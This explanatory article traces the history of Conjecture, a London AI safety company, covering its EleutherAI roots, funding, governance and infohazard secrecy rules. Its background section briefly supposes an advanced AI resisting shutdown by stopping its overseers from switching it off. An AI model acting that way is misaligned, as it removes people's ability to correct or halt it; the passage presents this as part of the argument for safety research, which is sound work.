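# Conjecture: from interpretability startup to cognitive emulation and campaigning against the AI race

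## What Conjecture was and where it came from

Conjecture was a for-profit AI safety company in London. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced it in April 2022, aiming to "scale alignment research" (Conjecture, 2022). Most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, an online volunteer collective that had spent two years building language models and giving them away. The company first tried to work out what goes on inside such models. Later it set out to build AI that reasons in human-like steps and whose abilities people could bound in advance, a plan it called cognitive emulation. Its staff also campaigned against the race to build ever more powerful AI. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending, and he has since worked as US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

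### Language models, alignment and the fear of AGI

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which no programmer sets by hand. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI unveiled in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Anyone with a model's weights can run it, retrain it or examine its internals, while a customer using a company's paid interface can only send text and read the reply. Much of the dispute about openness is about this difference in access.

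Capabilities are what an AI system can do, such as translating a contract or writing a computer virus. Alignment means getting the system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Capabilities research makes systems more powerful but doesn't necessarily make them better aligned. However, a model that follows instructions more faithfully is also more useful, so alignment work can add to capabilities, which troubled Conjecture from the start.

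Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks; superintelligence would far exceed them at nearly all. The case for fearing such AI starts with the scaling hypothesis. Language models have kept improving as their builders added parameters, data and computing power, and the hypothesis is a guess that this will continue, perhaps as far as AGI, without any new scientific idea. But training only rewards good outputs, so the builders can't tell what goals the network has learned or how it arrives at its answers. If such a system pursued a goal its makers never intended, and could out-plan and out-argue the people in charge, it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, since it could achieve nothing once off. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and repairing it, but the first serious failure of such a system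 might leave them no chance to repair it. People dispute every step of this argument, perhaps the scaling hypothesis most of all. EleutherAI (2021) recalled that the machine-learning world had been largely unimpressed by GPT-3.

### EleutherAI and its models

EleutherAI began half as a joke. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights or training text. In July 2020 Leahy came across a paper that made training at that scale look almost feasible for outsiders, and he said so on Discord, a group-chat service. Another member replied that they should try it "unironically". Leahy, Black and Leo Gao then founded their own chat server. Leahy still had free access to Google's chips for training neural networks from an earlier project, but the group did not expect to get very far with them.

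Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a group without formal membership, in which anyone could join the server, read nearly every discussion and take up a piece of the work. Members first had to make their own training data, so they assembled 800 gigabytes of text, called it the Pile, and put it online on New Year's Day 2021. The next day they announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing firm, would lend them processors for a model on the scale of GPT-3. Neither side paid the other, but in return EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, publish the model's weights and try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run.

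EleutherAI's first models, GPT-Neo, had 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Members considered them practice and left them on hard drives for months before publishing the weights on 21 March 2021. The attention the models received surprised the members. GPT-J followed in June 2021 with 6 billion parameters and performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. A worldwide shortage of graphics chips delayed the larger model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Training began in the second half of 2021, and the team continued past the planned end because the model was still improving. EleutherAI released the weights on 9 February 2022. At 20 billion parameters, the model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, so the group had still not met its original goal of a full replication.

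Stella Biderman, who later ran EleutherAI, wrote in a statement for the US Senate that three of its models were each the world's largest open-source language model when released. This is true with qualifications. Phang and colleagues limit the claim for GPT-Neo and GPT-J to English models of GPT's type. They also exclude Megatron-LM, an 11-billion-parameter model that was public before either, saying it did worse than much smaller models. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, called their model the largest only among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. They also found that five worked examples in the prompt helped their model far more than they helped GPT-3 and FairSeq models of similar size.

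This was hard to measure reliably. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the usual method checks whether the model gives the highest probability to the right letter. Members also tried checking the probability of the answer's words. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, the change of method alone made as much difference to the score as increasing the model's size from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters.

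### The defence of open release

Critics repeatedly asked whether people who feared AGI should release large language models. EleutherAI gave its fullest answer in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model*. EleutherAI argued that some safety research, especially interpretability, needs the weights of a large model. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. EleutherAI also argued that some abilities worth studying appear only at scale. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size could not end the world, and wanted people to study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

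They also thought secrecy was futile. They estimated that OpenAI had done more than 99 percent of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, because it showed that a simple recipe and enough money would suffice to build such a model. If volunteers with donated computers could copy the model, they reasoned, any well-funded group could too. They argued that troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already exploiting the same weakness in public debate that machine-written propaganda would, and that withholding models would not fix it. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy similarly argued that convincing machine-made text would keep getting cheaper "whether we release a model or not", but that EleutherAI could influence whether academics got to examine the technology.

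The 99 percent was a guess, but the forecast that others would follow held up well. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had fallen to a three-way tie for sixth-largest public model, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. This doesn't quite prove that EleutherAI's choices made no difference, because, according to EleutherAI's website, its members had contributed to BLOOM, one of the larger models. The evidence on the promised safety research is mixed. Outside researchers used GPT-J to find and edit facts stored in a model's weights, which nobody could have done through a paid interface. But EleutherAI offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B, useful for studying how abilities form, to anyone who asked, and had received no serious request by the time of the second retrospective.

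Even in 2021, the same writers would have withheld an unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. Their argument for openness applied to models that trailed OpenAI's, so the founders' later turn to secrecy is less of a reversal than it looks.

### Why some of them left to start a company

Part of the trouble was unpaid labour. Phang and colleagues report that volunteers joined projects with enthusiasm, then drifted off, delivered late or delivered nothing. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, people will not do boring work they dislike unless they are paid. Members were also hard to keep because they were learning skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and using them for free.

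Openness also caused problems, because members could think carefully about releasing a finished model but could not vet every remark in a public chat. Someone trying to make a model safer may discover a way to make it more powerful, and on a public server the finding is public before anyone has considered the risk. Such a finding is usually called an infohazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. EleutherAI's convention was to be public by default, whereas Conjecture would disclose nothing by default and review each piece of work before sharing it.

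The labour problem could be addressed without a closed company. Biderman came to much the same view of volunteer work in 2022, and she responded by turning EleutherAI into a nonprofit institute in early 2023, with paid staff who continued to work in the open. EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet* lists Leahy on the new board of directors. Conjecture differed because its founders worried about infohazards and bet that investors' money would let them grow quickly.

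### The founders and their announcement

Leahy, who became chief executive, had announced as an undergraduate in 2019 that he had replicated GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, while OpenAI was withholding its largest version. He planned to publish the weights, but others persuaded him to hold off. He later acknowledged errors in his measurements, and the model was much weaker than he had claimed. Black had been technical lead of EleutherAI's effort to build larger models and is the first author of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. Alfour had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos, so he knew more than the other two about managing a company.

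EleutherAI's retrospective describes the first team as three founders and five employees in a cramped shared office, while Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, remembered "a chaotic group of 7". The early staff included Adam Shimi, previously an independent alignment researcher. The company had grown to 18 full-time staff by the time of the retrospective, and Leahy counted 20 in February 2024.

In their April 2022 announcement, the founders promised to work on prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with existing methods. They assumed that these methods would probably lead to AGI, and soon. They wanted to try thinking of language models as simulators that can produce many different characters and kinds of text, rather than as agents with goals. They also wanted to develop mechanistic interpretability methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters, and suggested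 training one language model to label the internal parts of another. A third project was a history of approaches to alignment, partly to recover ideas that researchers had abandoned too quickly. Shimi would run a programme to host independent theorists and train new ones. The founders felt closest in spirit to Redwood Research, another alignment group, and shared with the AI company Anthropic an interest in interpretability and a belief in scaling.

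In the announcement, the founders said they intended to train and study state-of-the-art models "without pushing the capabilities frontier". That is possible for a group that stays a step behind the leaders, as EleutherAI had, but a company with products to sell has less freedom to stay behind than a volunteer group. The founders also wrote of alignment throughout the 2022 announcement, including value learning (the attempt to have AI pick up human values), and did not distinguish it from control. By 2024 Leahy was separating the two. He described control as knowing what a system can and cannot do and having it do exactly what people tell it, and alignment as the much harder problem of making a system want what people want. Conjecture's *Our Story* says the founders had always believed that control was the core difficulty of advanced AI and set up the company to solve it, but given what they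 wrote in 2022, "always" is probably hindsight.

### Founding dates and timeline

Sources date Conjecture's founding to late 2021, March 2022 or April 2022. Outside researchers who assessed the company in 2023 counted from late 2021, when they say a team of four started. Conjecture itself gives March 2022, which is also when EleutherAI's retrospective places the official launch. The company was announced publicly on 8 April 2022.

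- July 2020: Leahy, Black and Gao found EleutherAI.
- March and June 2021: EleutherAI releases GPT-Neo and then GPT-J.
- 9 February 2022: EleutherAI releases the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B.
- March 2022: Conjecture officially launches in London.
- 8 April 2022: Conjecture announces itself and its research aims.
- July 2022: Leahy makes Conjecture's infohazard policy public.
- Early 2023: The company presents its new main plan in Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*.
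- November 2023: Leahy takes part in the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- 2 December 2024: Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, publish their plans for 2025 and beyond.
- March 2026: Leahy announces that Conjecture is drawing to a close and joins ControlAI.

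## A safety company paid for by venture capital

In 2022 most independent AI safety groups lived on donations. Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then pay for it. Conjecture's founders decided to take money from investors instead. They gave their reasons in the April 2022 announcement and, over the following two days, in a public question-and-answer thread, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022), where Leahy did most of the answering. Their case comes down to four premises:

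- Safety research has to grow fast, because AGI may be only a few years away.
- Investors can supply more money than donors, and sooner.
- Products can pay for the research without advancing the frontier of AI.
- The founders can keep control of the company by choosing investors who accept their terms.

The conclusion depends on all of these assumptions. If the products made AI more powerful, Conjecture would be funding safety research by adding to the danger. If investors took control, they could stop the research.

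### Growing fast

Leahy thought AGI might arrive within five years, and said in a 2022 interview that even a 30 percent chance of this was enough to change what a safety group should do now. Since nobody knew which approach to alignment would work, he wanted to fund many at once. He hoped that within five years Conjecture would be able to use a billion dollars to set up many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing its own idea.

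In April 2022 he expected to run short of good people before anything else. But he later said that about one in three applicants in the first hiring round was very good, and that he had projects ready for people he could not afford to hire. So Conjecture was short of money, at least in its first year.

The anonymous outside researchers who assessed Conjecture in 2023 still thought it had grown too quickly. They argued that a research group should stay small until it has found a promising line of work, just as start-ups usually stay small until they have found something customers want. They thought growing early was riskier in safety research, because it is much harder to tell whether an idea about alignment is good than whether a product is selling. A large team also finds it harder to change direction, since people defend their existing projects. The researchers advised Conjecture to stop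 hiring junior staff.

Conjecture changed direction in late 2022, and many of its interpretability researchers left afterwards, so growing early had a downside. But staying small while looking for the right idea also takes time, and Leahy thought there was very little left. Someone who expects AGI in twenty years should probably agree with the critics that Conjecture grew too early.

### Investors and donors

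Conjecture named seven backers. Nat Friedman had been chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, and Daniel Gross was an investor who had co-founded a programme for start-ups. Patrick and John Collison founded the payments company Stripe. Arthur Breitman co-founded Tezos, the cryptocurrency Alfour had worked on. Andrej Karpathy was an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture did not say how much each had invested.

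Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked in the thread why Conjecture needed investors when donors such as FTX had so much money. Leahy replied that the founders had wanted around eight digits in funding to get started. He said donors at the time mostly made small and medium grants and were less keen on unproven teams with unusual ideas. They also attached more conditions than Silicon Valley investors did, which had surprised some of the founders. The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's new charity, had not existed when they began looking for money. Leahy later added that a company that earns its own income can last longer than one that depends on grants, and that a for-profit can hire more easily. He also pointed out that the Future Fund itself advised many charities to consider becoming businesses.

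Leahy did not claim that investors would always be the better source of funding. He said he would have changed his plans if Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor to AI safety, and FTX had offered him $200 million a year for alignment research.

Conjecture soon went to the donors anyway, and in August 2022 it was discussing its plans with the Future Fund's staff and about 15 regrantors, who give away money on a larger fund's behalf. According to the 2023 critics, Conjecture tried to raise a second large round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism so it could concentrate on alignment research. The round largely failed, and Conjecture returned to ordinary venture capital. The critics also say its growth slowed in 2023 mainly because it could not raise enough money.

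FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and an American jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The collapse removed one of Conjecture's investors and one of the two donors that Leahy had thought rich enough to change his mind. Because Bankman-Fried was both, relying on investors gave Conjecture less protection than it might seem. It is unclear whether the collapse caused the failed round, since the critics do not say when the round failed or mention FTX as a cause.

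### How much money Conjecture raised

The critics put the sum at roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and said Conjecture might have raised more since. Conjecture did not dispute the figure in its published reply. Longterm Wiki says, without giving a source, that Conjecture raised more than $30 million in a Series A, the usual name for a start-up's first big round of venture capital. It also puts the staff at 30 to 40.

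The company's accounts help settle this. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a web page that reproduces data from the British company register, shows 21 employees in 2024, four fewer than the year before. Conjecture had £2.86 million in the bank at the end of 2024, £4.8 million less than a year earlier, so it must have started the year with about £7.7 million, then worth nearly $10 million. If it had raised only $10 million in 2022, it could hardly have paid about 20 people for most of two years and still had almost all of the money. It must have had another source of money, which is unlikely to have been its products.

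Its debts suggest how much more. Conjecture's liabilities fell from about £21 million at the end of 2023 to less than £0.4 million a year later, but it never had enough cash to repay that much. Early investors often provide money under an agreement that later converts into shares, and until then the company may have to count it as debt. If that happened here, investors had put in something like £20 million, or about $26 million, by the end of 2023. This is only an inference from two totals. Some of the debt may have been ordinary loans that a lender forgave, and accountants sometimes revalue agreements that convert into shares upwards as a company grows.

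The $10 million figure for Conjecture's funding is reasonable for 2022 but probably too low for the company's whole history. A total above $20 million fits the accounts, but there is no good evidence for a single $30 million round.

### Products that stay behind the frontier

The founders had no particular product in mind when they started. Leahy thought GPT-3 had made far more products possible than anyone had built. Most would be dull, such as software that speeds up routine company tasks, but they could make money without any advance in the underlying models. Conjecture planned to spend its first few months on infrastructure and its own models, then try several products and keep the popular ones. A separate team would build the products so that researchers could focus on research. Leahy said investors wanted to see progress more than profit and would not have wanted him to settle on one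 product too early.

Perez objected that profitable products tend to speed up the race between AI companies. Leahy answered that Conjecture didn't need to compete on capabilities, since existing models already offered more opportunities than all the companies in the field could use. Another participant in adamShimi's thread pointed out that Conjecture's website called it an "artificial general intelligence company", which other companies might well take to mean that it had joined the race. Leahy agreed that the wording was overzealous and promised to change it. He also admitted that he had no reliable way to prove to competitors that Conjecture was not racing them.

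Elsewhere in the same thread he explained why Conjecture trained its own large models when Redwood Research, he believed, made do with public ones. He said that some of the properties he wanted to study might appear only in models close to the state of the art, and that such models would also help Conjecture make better products. The second reason weakens his answer to Perez, because it gives a company that makes its money from products a reason to keep closing the gap with the leaders, even if it never means to overtake them.

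The critics described how this might happen. If Conjecture found a product that sold well, a competitor could copy it using a stronger model, perhaps one rented from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train a stronger model itself or rent one. Renting would send its customers' money to the companies whose work it feared. Even if Conjecture stayed ahead of the copies, its success might persuade other investors to put more money into AI.

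Conjecture released its first product, Verbalize, in early 2023. It turned recorded speech into text for individual users. The critics found it easy to use but, as far as they could tell, no more capable than Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI had already given away. They knew of no detailed test, and the product was too new for them to expect much success. Several companies were selling similar tools. Verbalize shows that Conjecture could release a product without advancing the frontier, but a product built on abilities that everyone already has is hard to make money from because others can easily match it.

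The critics estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff were working on products by then. Leahy had said that product work would not take people away from safety research. That may have been true of individual researchers, but the same investment paid both groups, so until the products earned money, paying product engineers left less for hiring researchers.

The products' earnings are unknown. British law lets small companies leave their sales out of their public accounts, and Endole lists Conjecture's turnover as unreported. Conjecture's cash fell by £4.8 million during 2024, so it is very unlikely that sales covered its costs. Products were supposed to pay for the research, but Buteau reports in *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a second-hand summary, that a shortage of funds and commercial competition pushed the company towards a new product in 2025.

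### Who controlled the company

Start-up investors usually want some say in return for their money, often through voting shares and a board seat. Leahy said in April 2022 that Conjecture had kept control of its board and voting shares. He held the only board seat and would have a triple vote if the board grew. The founders held a supermajority of the voting shares, and they had told investors that they meant to keep it permanently if they could, even if the company went public.

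The company register broadly fits this account. Black was also a director until resigning in December 2023, and Leahy is now the only one. The register lists Leahy as the only person with significant control, which in British law usually means someone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes, so no single investor seems to have come close to controlling Conjecture. The critics believed that investors together owned about a third of the company. Endole lists only one shareholder, which is hard to reconcile with the critics' estimate, but its count may be incomplete, and some investors may have held only a right to future shares.

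Founders who choose their own investors can also turn down those who care only about returns. The critics doubted that Conjecture had done this. They pointed out that Friedman had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly supported open-source software, which seemed at odds with Conjecture's policy of keeping its research secret by default. A commenter who had talked to current and former staff disagreed. He thought the backers he knew of cared about the mission more than most investors do, and that all of them had understood what they were funding. He also noted that individuals who invest their own money often act partly on their beliefs. But several people had told the critics that Conjecture emphasised products much more to investors than to donors. One safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he told investors he was very interested in products, even though the company was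 mainly about safety. Both sides relied on private conversations, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Both accounts could also be true, since the critics never claimed that Leahy had hidden his interest in safety from anyone.

But voting control has limits even when the investors are well chosen. They cannot outvote the founder, but they can decline to invest again, and a company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money. Voting control also does nothing to restrain the founder. One participant in the 2022 thread asked what would keep Conjecture working for humanity if it were the first to build an AGI that it understood and could trust. Leahy said that people had no reliable way to bind themselves like this, and that most attempts were "security theater". He could only point to his past conduct and pledge to stay in control of the company, which gives some protection against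 greedy investors but would not stop him from changing his mind.

The critics wanted a firmer arrangement they called "springing governance", in which voting power would pass to a board of outside advisers after an agreed event, such as investment passing a set amount or signs that AGI was near. Investors would keep their financial stake. The critics thought Conjecture's structure was worse than OpenAI's, in which a nonprofit controlled the business and investors' profits were capped. But OpenAI's arrangement proved weaker than it looked in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The outside board proposed for Conjecture could likewise have restrained its founders only if staff and investors accepted its decisions.

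### Conjecture's reply to its critics

The critics' main complaint about money was that Conjecture had no clear plan for handling conflicts between profit and safety. They thought OpenAI had started with safety in mind but had done far more to advance capabilities, and they expected the same of any for-profit AI company that could not explain how it would avoid this. But they said Conjecture had contributed far less to the AI race than OpenAI or Anthropic.

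Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and refused to answer it point by point. They objected that much of it came from their confidential discussions with the Future Fund in August 2022. The critics denied this and said that more than 90 percent rested on public information and their own impressions. Conjecture's leaders also argued that the criticism about the profit motive was misdirected. In their view, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because their founders had always wanted to, and would have done so without pressure from investors. They said that anyone who wanted to end the race should call for a ban on superintelligence and oppose those companies.

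This may be a fair account of the three companies. It also fits the founders' confidence in their own structure. If leaders determine a company's direction, then a company whose leaders want safety has little to fear from its investors. But the account doesn't cover what Conjecture would do if it ran short of money, which was the more likely danger for a company of its size. Its leaders could then have to build whatever would sell, even if they had no wish to build superintelligence.

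### A safety discovery that also improves the product

Leahy himself gave an example of how safety and profit might conflict. In his example, a researcher adjusts a neural network to make it easier to understand, and one change happens to make it five times more efficient. Leahy was sure that such things would happen. In the thread he said it was almost certain that some interpretability work would have very dangerous results, such as better ways to train models.

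A charity that made this discovery could keep it secret and lose little. Conjecture would also have to consider its product. With a fivefold saving, it could train a much larger model for the same money and sell something better. The founders' rule against pushing the frontier would even allow this, provided the new model was still weaker than the best ones elsewhere. However, each use of the discovery would bring Conjecture closer to the leaders. The discovery would also be hard to hide, because competitors would see a small company offering good results at a low price and try to work out how it was done. EleutherAI had made much the same argument about GPT-3.

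Other discoveries would not cause this problem. If researchers found a way to detect when a speech model had probably misheard a word, a tool like Verbalize could mark that word for the user to check. Customers would get a more reliable product, and competitors would learn little that helped them build more powerful AI. The founders' argument would be strong if most safety research were like this. But Leahy thought that alignment work almost always adds to capabilities, so on his own view, discoveries that caused this problem would be common.

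Conjecture had promised to ask outside researchers about the risks of its products before releasing them, which would have helped if those researchers were free to say no. Leahy would still have made the decision, because he ran both the research and the business. At the end of 2024, Conjecture had enough cash for about seven more months at that year's rate of spending. No investor could outvote Leahy, so even then he could have left a valuable discovery unused, but he would have needed another way to pay the next year's salaries.

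## The rules on keeping research secret

Leahy expected safety research to keep revealing ways to make AI more powerful, so Conjecture needed rules about who could know about them. The founders had said in April 2022 that they would disclose nothing by default. On 29 July they published the detailed rules in Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which applied to employees, interns and outside collaborators.

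The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "infohazard" for harmful information in a 2011 paper, and people apply it both to bomb-making instructions and to a hint that someone belongs to a persecuted minority. Some use it only for information that hurts whoever learns it. Two weeks before Conjecture published its rules, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asked people not to use the word for information that endangers everyone if it spreads. Liu and Writer call such information an external information hazard, or "exfohazard", in *Can Knowledge Hurt You*.

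Conjecture kept the older word but narrowed its meaning to findings that would directly speed up progress towards AGI. An embarrassing email didn't count, even if the company might want to hide it. The obvious examples were code, techniques and theories that help train neural networks faster. But staff also had to hide that Conjecture was using, or was even interested in, a published technique for faster training. Machine-learning researchers publish far more ideas than anyone can test, so a competitor could learn something useful just from knowing which ones Conjecture had picked out.

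### Three levels of secrecy

Every project had one of three levels:

- **Secret:** only people on a written list could know about the project. The list could include outsiders.
- **Private:** the project was open to one or more groups, such as everyone at Conjecture, or Conjecture and Redwood Research. Nobody could describe it in a paper or on a public forum. Conjecture advised staff to use this level sparingly because its boundaries were vague.
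- **Public:** anyone could know. Conjecture treated this as irreversible.

Where they could, staff classified whole projects and code repositories rather than single ideas, because one secret is easier to keep track of than a hundred. The drawback was that harmless material was kept secret along with the dangerous part.

Leahy was the "infohazard coordinator", with access to every secret and private project. Alfour, Black and Shimi were next in line, in that order. When a new project began, Leahy and the project's leader chose its level of secrecy. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities started as secret.

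Conjecture kept secrets from its own staff as well as from outsiders, and explained why with a simple calculation. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of keeping the company's secrets, and they act independently, the chance that all of them do is *p* to the power *n*. With 30 people who are each 99 percent reliable, the chance is 74 percent. At 95 percent reliability it falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent to 4 percent. If only five people know, and each is 95 percent reliable, the chance is 77 percent. Colleagues who share an office and a culture are not really independent, but secrets are still safer when fewer people know them.

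Conjecture told staff to share secrets on a "need to know" basis, and in speech rather than writing where possible. Staff who were asked directly whether they were hiding things were to admit it and explain why. Otherwise, Conjecture advised them to talk about something else and not reveal that there was a secret. It also warned them against bragging to romantic partners.

The founders knew the secrecy rules would be hard on people. Most employees were young immigrants whose colleagues made up much of their social life, and they would be unable to discuss their work with some of those colleagues. The founders also saw stress as a security risk, since lonely people are more likely to talk. They considered giving everyone at least some open work, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project, but promised neither.

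### A training trick under these rules

Suppose a researcher on a public project wants to find out when a language model learns grammar. She trains one on simple sentences first and harder ones later. The model unexpectedly reaches its usual score with 40 percent less computing power, so her study of how abilities form has also produced a more efficient way to train models.

She should assume that the result is dangerous, keep it out of the team's chat and speak to her project leader or Leahy. They go over what the finding covers, where it has been written down, who already knows and who needs to know. The trick would almost certainly become a separate secret project, while the grammar study could stay public if it made sense without the trick. Her notes and code go into a folder that only people on the list can open. If the colleague at the next desk has seen the graph, his name goes on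 the list too. The members can agree in writing that certain details are safe to share more widely, and those details then count as private.

Next she wants an engineer to test the trick on a larger model. She asks the project leader, and the other members can object. Leahy settles any disagreement. He can also veto someone all the members want, though he is supposed to do so only when he knows something they don't. A few weeks later, a stranger at a conference describes nearly the same trick to her. She may listen, but she can't say what she knows, even if they will never meet again.

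Then she finds the trick in a three-year-old paper. She still isn't free to discuss it, because the rules also treat Conjecture's use of a published method for faster training as an infohazard.

Publishing a secret project required two decisions. First, everyone on the secret list, and Leahy, had to agree to make the project private. Then everyone on the project had to agree to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. One reluctant colleague could block a paper that everyone else wanted to release. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as the outsiders, but had not confirmed anyone when it published the policy. Anyone who wanted to make public work secret again had to persuade Leahy and, in most cases, the project leader. Conjecture also urged care in doing so, since a sudden attempt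 to hide something can draw attention to it.

If she let the trick slip at a party, she would have to tell the project leader and Leahy before going back to the people who had heard it. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes, especially in the first few months, but would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and the people who knew the secret could see how he reached his decision. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide.

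### The case for secrecy

Conjecture predicts that people working on alignment will discover ways to make AI more capable, which few researchers would dispute. It also argues that such discoveries are dangerous now, because companies are already racing towards AGI and would use them before anyone knew how to align it. This second claim is much less certain, because it depends on short timelines and on each discovery significantly speeding up progress.

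Leahy also argued, in adamShimi's question-and-answer thread, that a company can publish withheld research later but can't take back what it has published. He said Conjecture was not against publishing, but that secrecy by default would force it to think about each release in advance instead of trying to limit the damage afterwards. Conjecture added that people usually can't tell beforehand which leaks will be serious, so it was safer to treat a doubtful finding as dangerous until someone had checked it.

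The asymmetry is the best part of the argument, but it only works if someone later reconsiders whether the secrets should stay secret. Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, when project leaders would also update their lists of who knew what. It did not schedule reviews of whether each project still needed to be secret. Someone had to propose one, and a busy team that had moved on to other work would have little reason to.

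Conjecture acknowledged the value of sharing ideas. It estimated that 99 percent of them are "brain food" for other researchers rather than solutions, and are worth nothing unless passed on. It also let staff discuss an idea freely if it helped alignment and was very unlikely to improve capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with its rule that any project that could conceivably advance capabilities must be secret. One reader complained that the document explained how to handle an infohazard but hardly helped anyone recognise one. In practice, much would have depended on how cautious Leahy and the project leaders were.

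### What researchers lose

Beren (2023), a former Conjecture researcher, made the fullest criticism in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*. He wrote that he had believed in such rules when he entered the field but had turned against them after seeing them in practice. He didn't name Conjecture. He agreed that someone who found a way to train models 100 times faster should keep quiet, but complained that people used secrecy far too often.

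He wrote that people had often told him they had a very dangerous idea, and that when he eventually heard it, it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. He thought secrecy made this mistake more likely. Someone who believes an idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to spend days searching old papers for it or weeks testing it, and colleagues who haven't heard the idea can't point out that it doesn't work. Researchers also rarely publish failures, so an idea that seems to be missing from the literature may be one that several doctoral students have already tried and dropped.

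Beren proposed calling a finding infohazardous only with strong evidence that it meets four conditions. It must advance capabilities more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and it must work on real systems at scale. It must also be new to the field and have no value for safety. The invented training trick would fail at least two of these conditions, because it was in an old paper and came out of a study of how abilities form. Beren would let the researcher publish, whereas Conjecture would keep her result secret unless everyone agreed to release it.

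His tests may be too strict to catch some dangerous research. One reader imagined a world with good aeroplanes and no rockets. The first rockets would fly worse than any aeroplane, or not at all, so a rule based only on flight performance would let their designers publish everything. Similarly, a missing piece of some new kind of AI might look useless until someone had the other pieces. However, Conjecture's founders expected AGI to come from existing methods, so they thought a dangerous discovery would usually improve performance in ways they could measure.

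Conjecture could answer that its rules left room for feedback, since a secret list could include outsiders and a private project could be open to another organisation. Beren doubted that a small trusted circle would be enough. He expected its members to soon have too many requests to handle, and thought most of the ideas needed to solve alignment would probably come from people outside it. He also argued that capabilities researchers share their work freely, so a safety field that doesn't will fall further behind them. This is a serious problem for Conjecture, which wanted safety research to catch up.

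The rules could also slow down work inside the company. One reader from Lightcone, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, commented on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, objecting to unanimous decisions and warning that outside reviewers could turn a wait of days into months. The reader also suggested deadlines for the coordinator, such as a same-day answer on whether someone could share private work with a particular person. Another reader pointed out that the more people knew a secret, the harder it became to release. This is backwards in a way, because by Conjecture's own arithmetic those secrets are the most likely to leak anyway.

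### Power and outside checks

Only Leahy could see all of Conjecture's research. The Lightcone reader thought this would be bad for Leahy, who would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and suggested that two people should know everything. The anonymous critics of 2023 were more worried about the staff, who might not know enough to tell whether Conjecture was adding to the danger from AI. Beren described how a dishonest leader of any organization could exploit such rules by claiming that his reasons were too dangerous to share, or by keeping employees from comparing notes about his behaviour.

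Conjecture answered that senior managers had to follow the same rules and that Leahy had his reputation at stake. It also wanted secrecy to carry no prestige, and noted that a junior engineer might know things that a senior one did not. In practice, though, Beren had seen access to secrets become a mark of status. He named no cases, so it is hard to know how much of this happened at Conjecture. But the formal protection was weak, because the person with the most secrets also ruled on most leaks, and the critics believed that he could overturn the policy as chief executive.

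Conjecture's work was even harder to judge from outside. In adamShimi's thread, someone asked whether interpretability tools built for current models would work on more general AI systems. Leahy said he expected so, but his reasons might be infohazardous and would have to go through an internal review before he could share them. Another participant later asked what the review had decided, and the thread shows no reply. Readers couldn't tell whether Leahy had a good reason or just a hunch.

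Secrecy can hide a lack of results. In Beren's view, a person who claims to have a dangerous idea looks both clever and responsible, and nobody can prove the claim wrong. He compared it to a stock that investors can't bet against, so its price only goes up. He thought most people made such claims sincerely, but that the incentives would still produce too many of them.

Conjecture's conduct in 2022 doesn't fit the cynical view that it kept research secret to look good. In a November retrospective, Leahy and three colleagues wrote that most of their efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment, when they could have hinted at hidden successes. They also promised to publish faster and with less polish to get more criticism, except where infohazards were involved. Ben Pace commented on the retrospective that he had urged the team to publish its ideas so that others could evaluate them,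 and that he was glad it had now published many.

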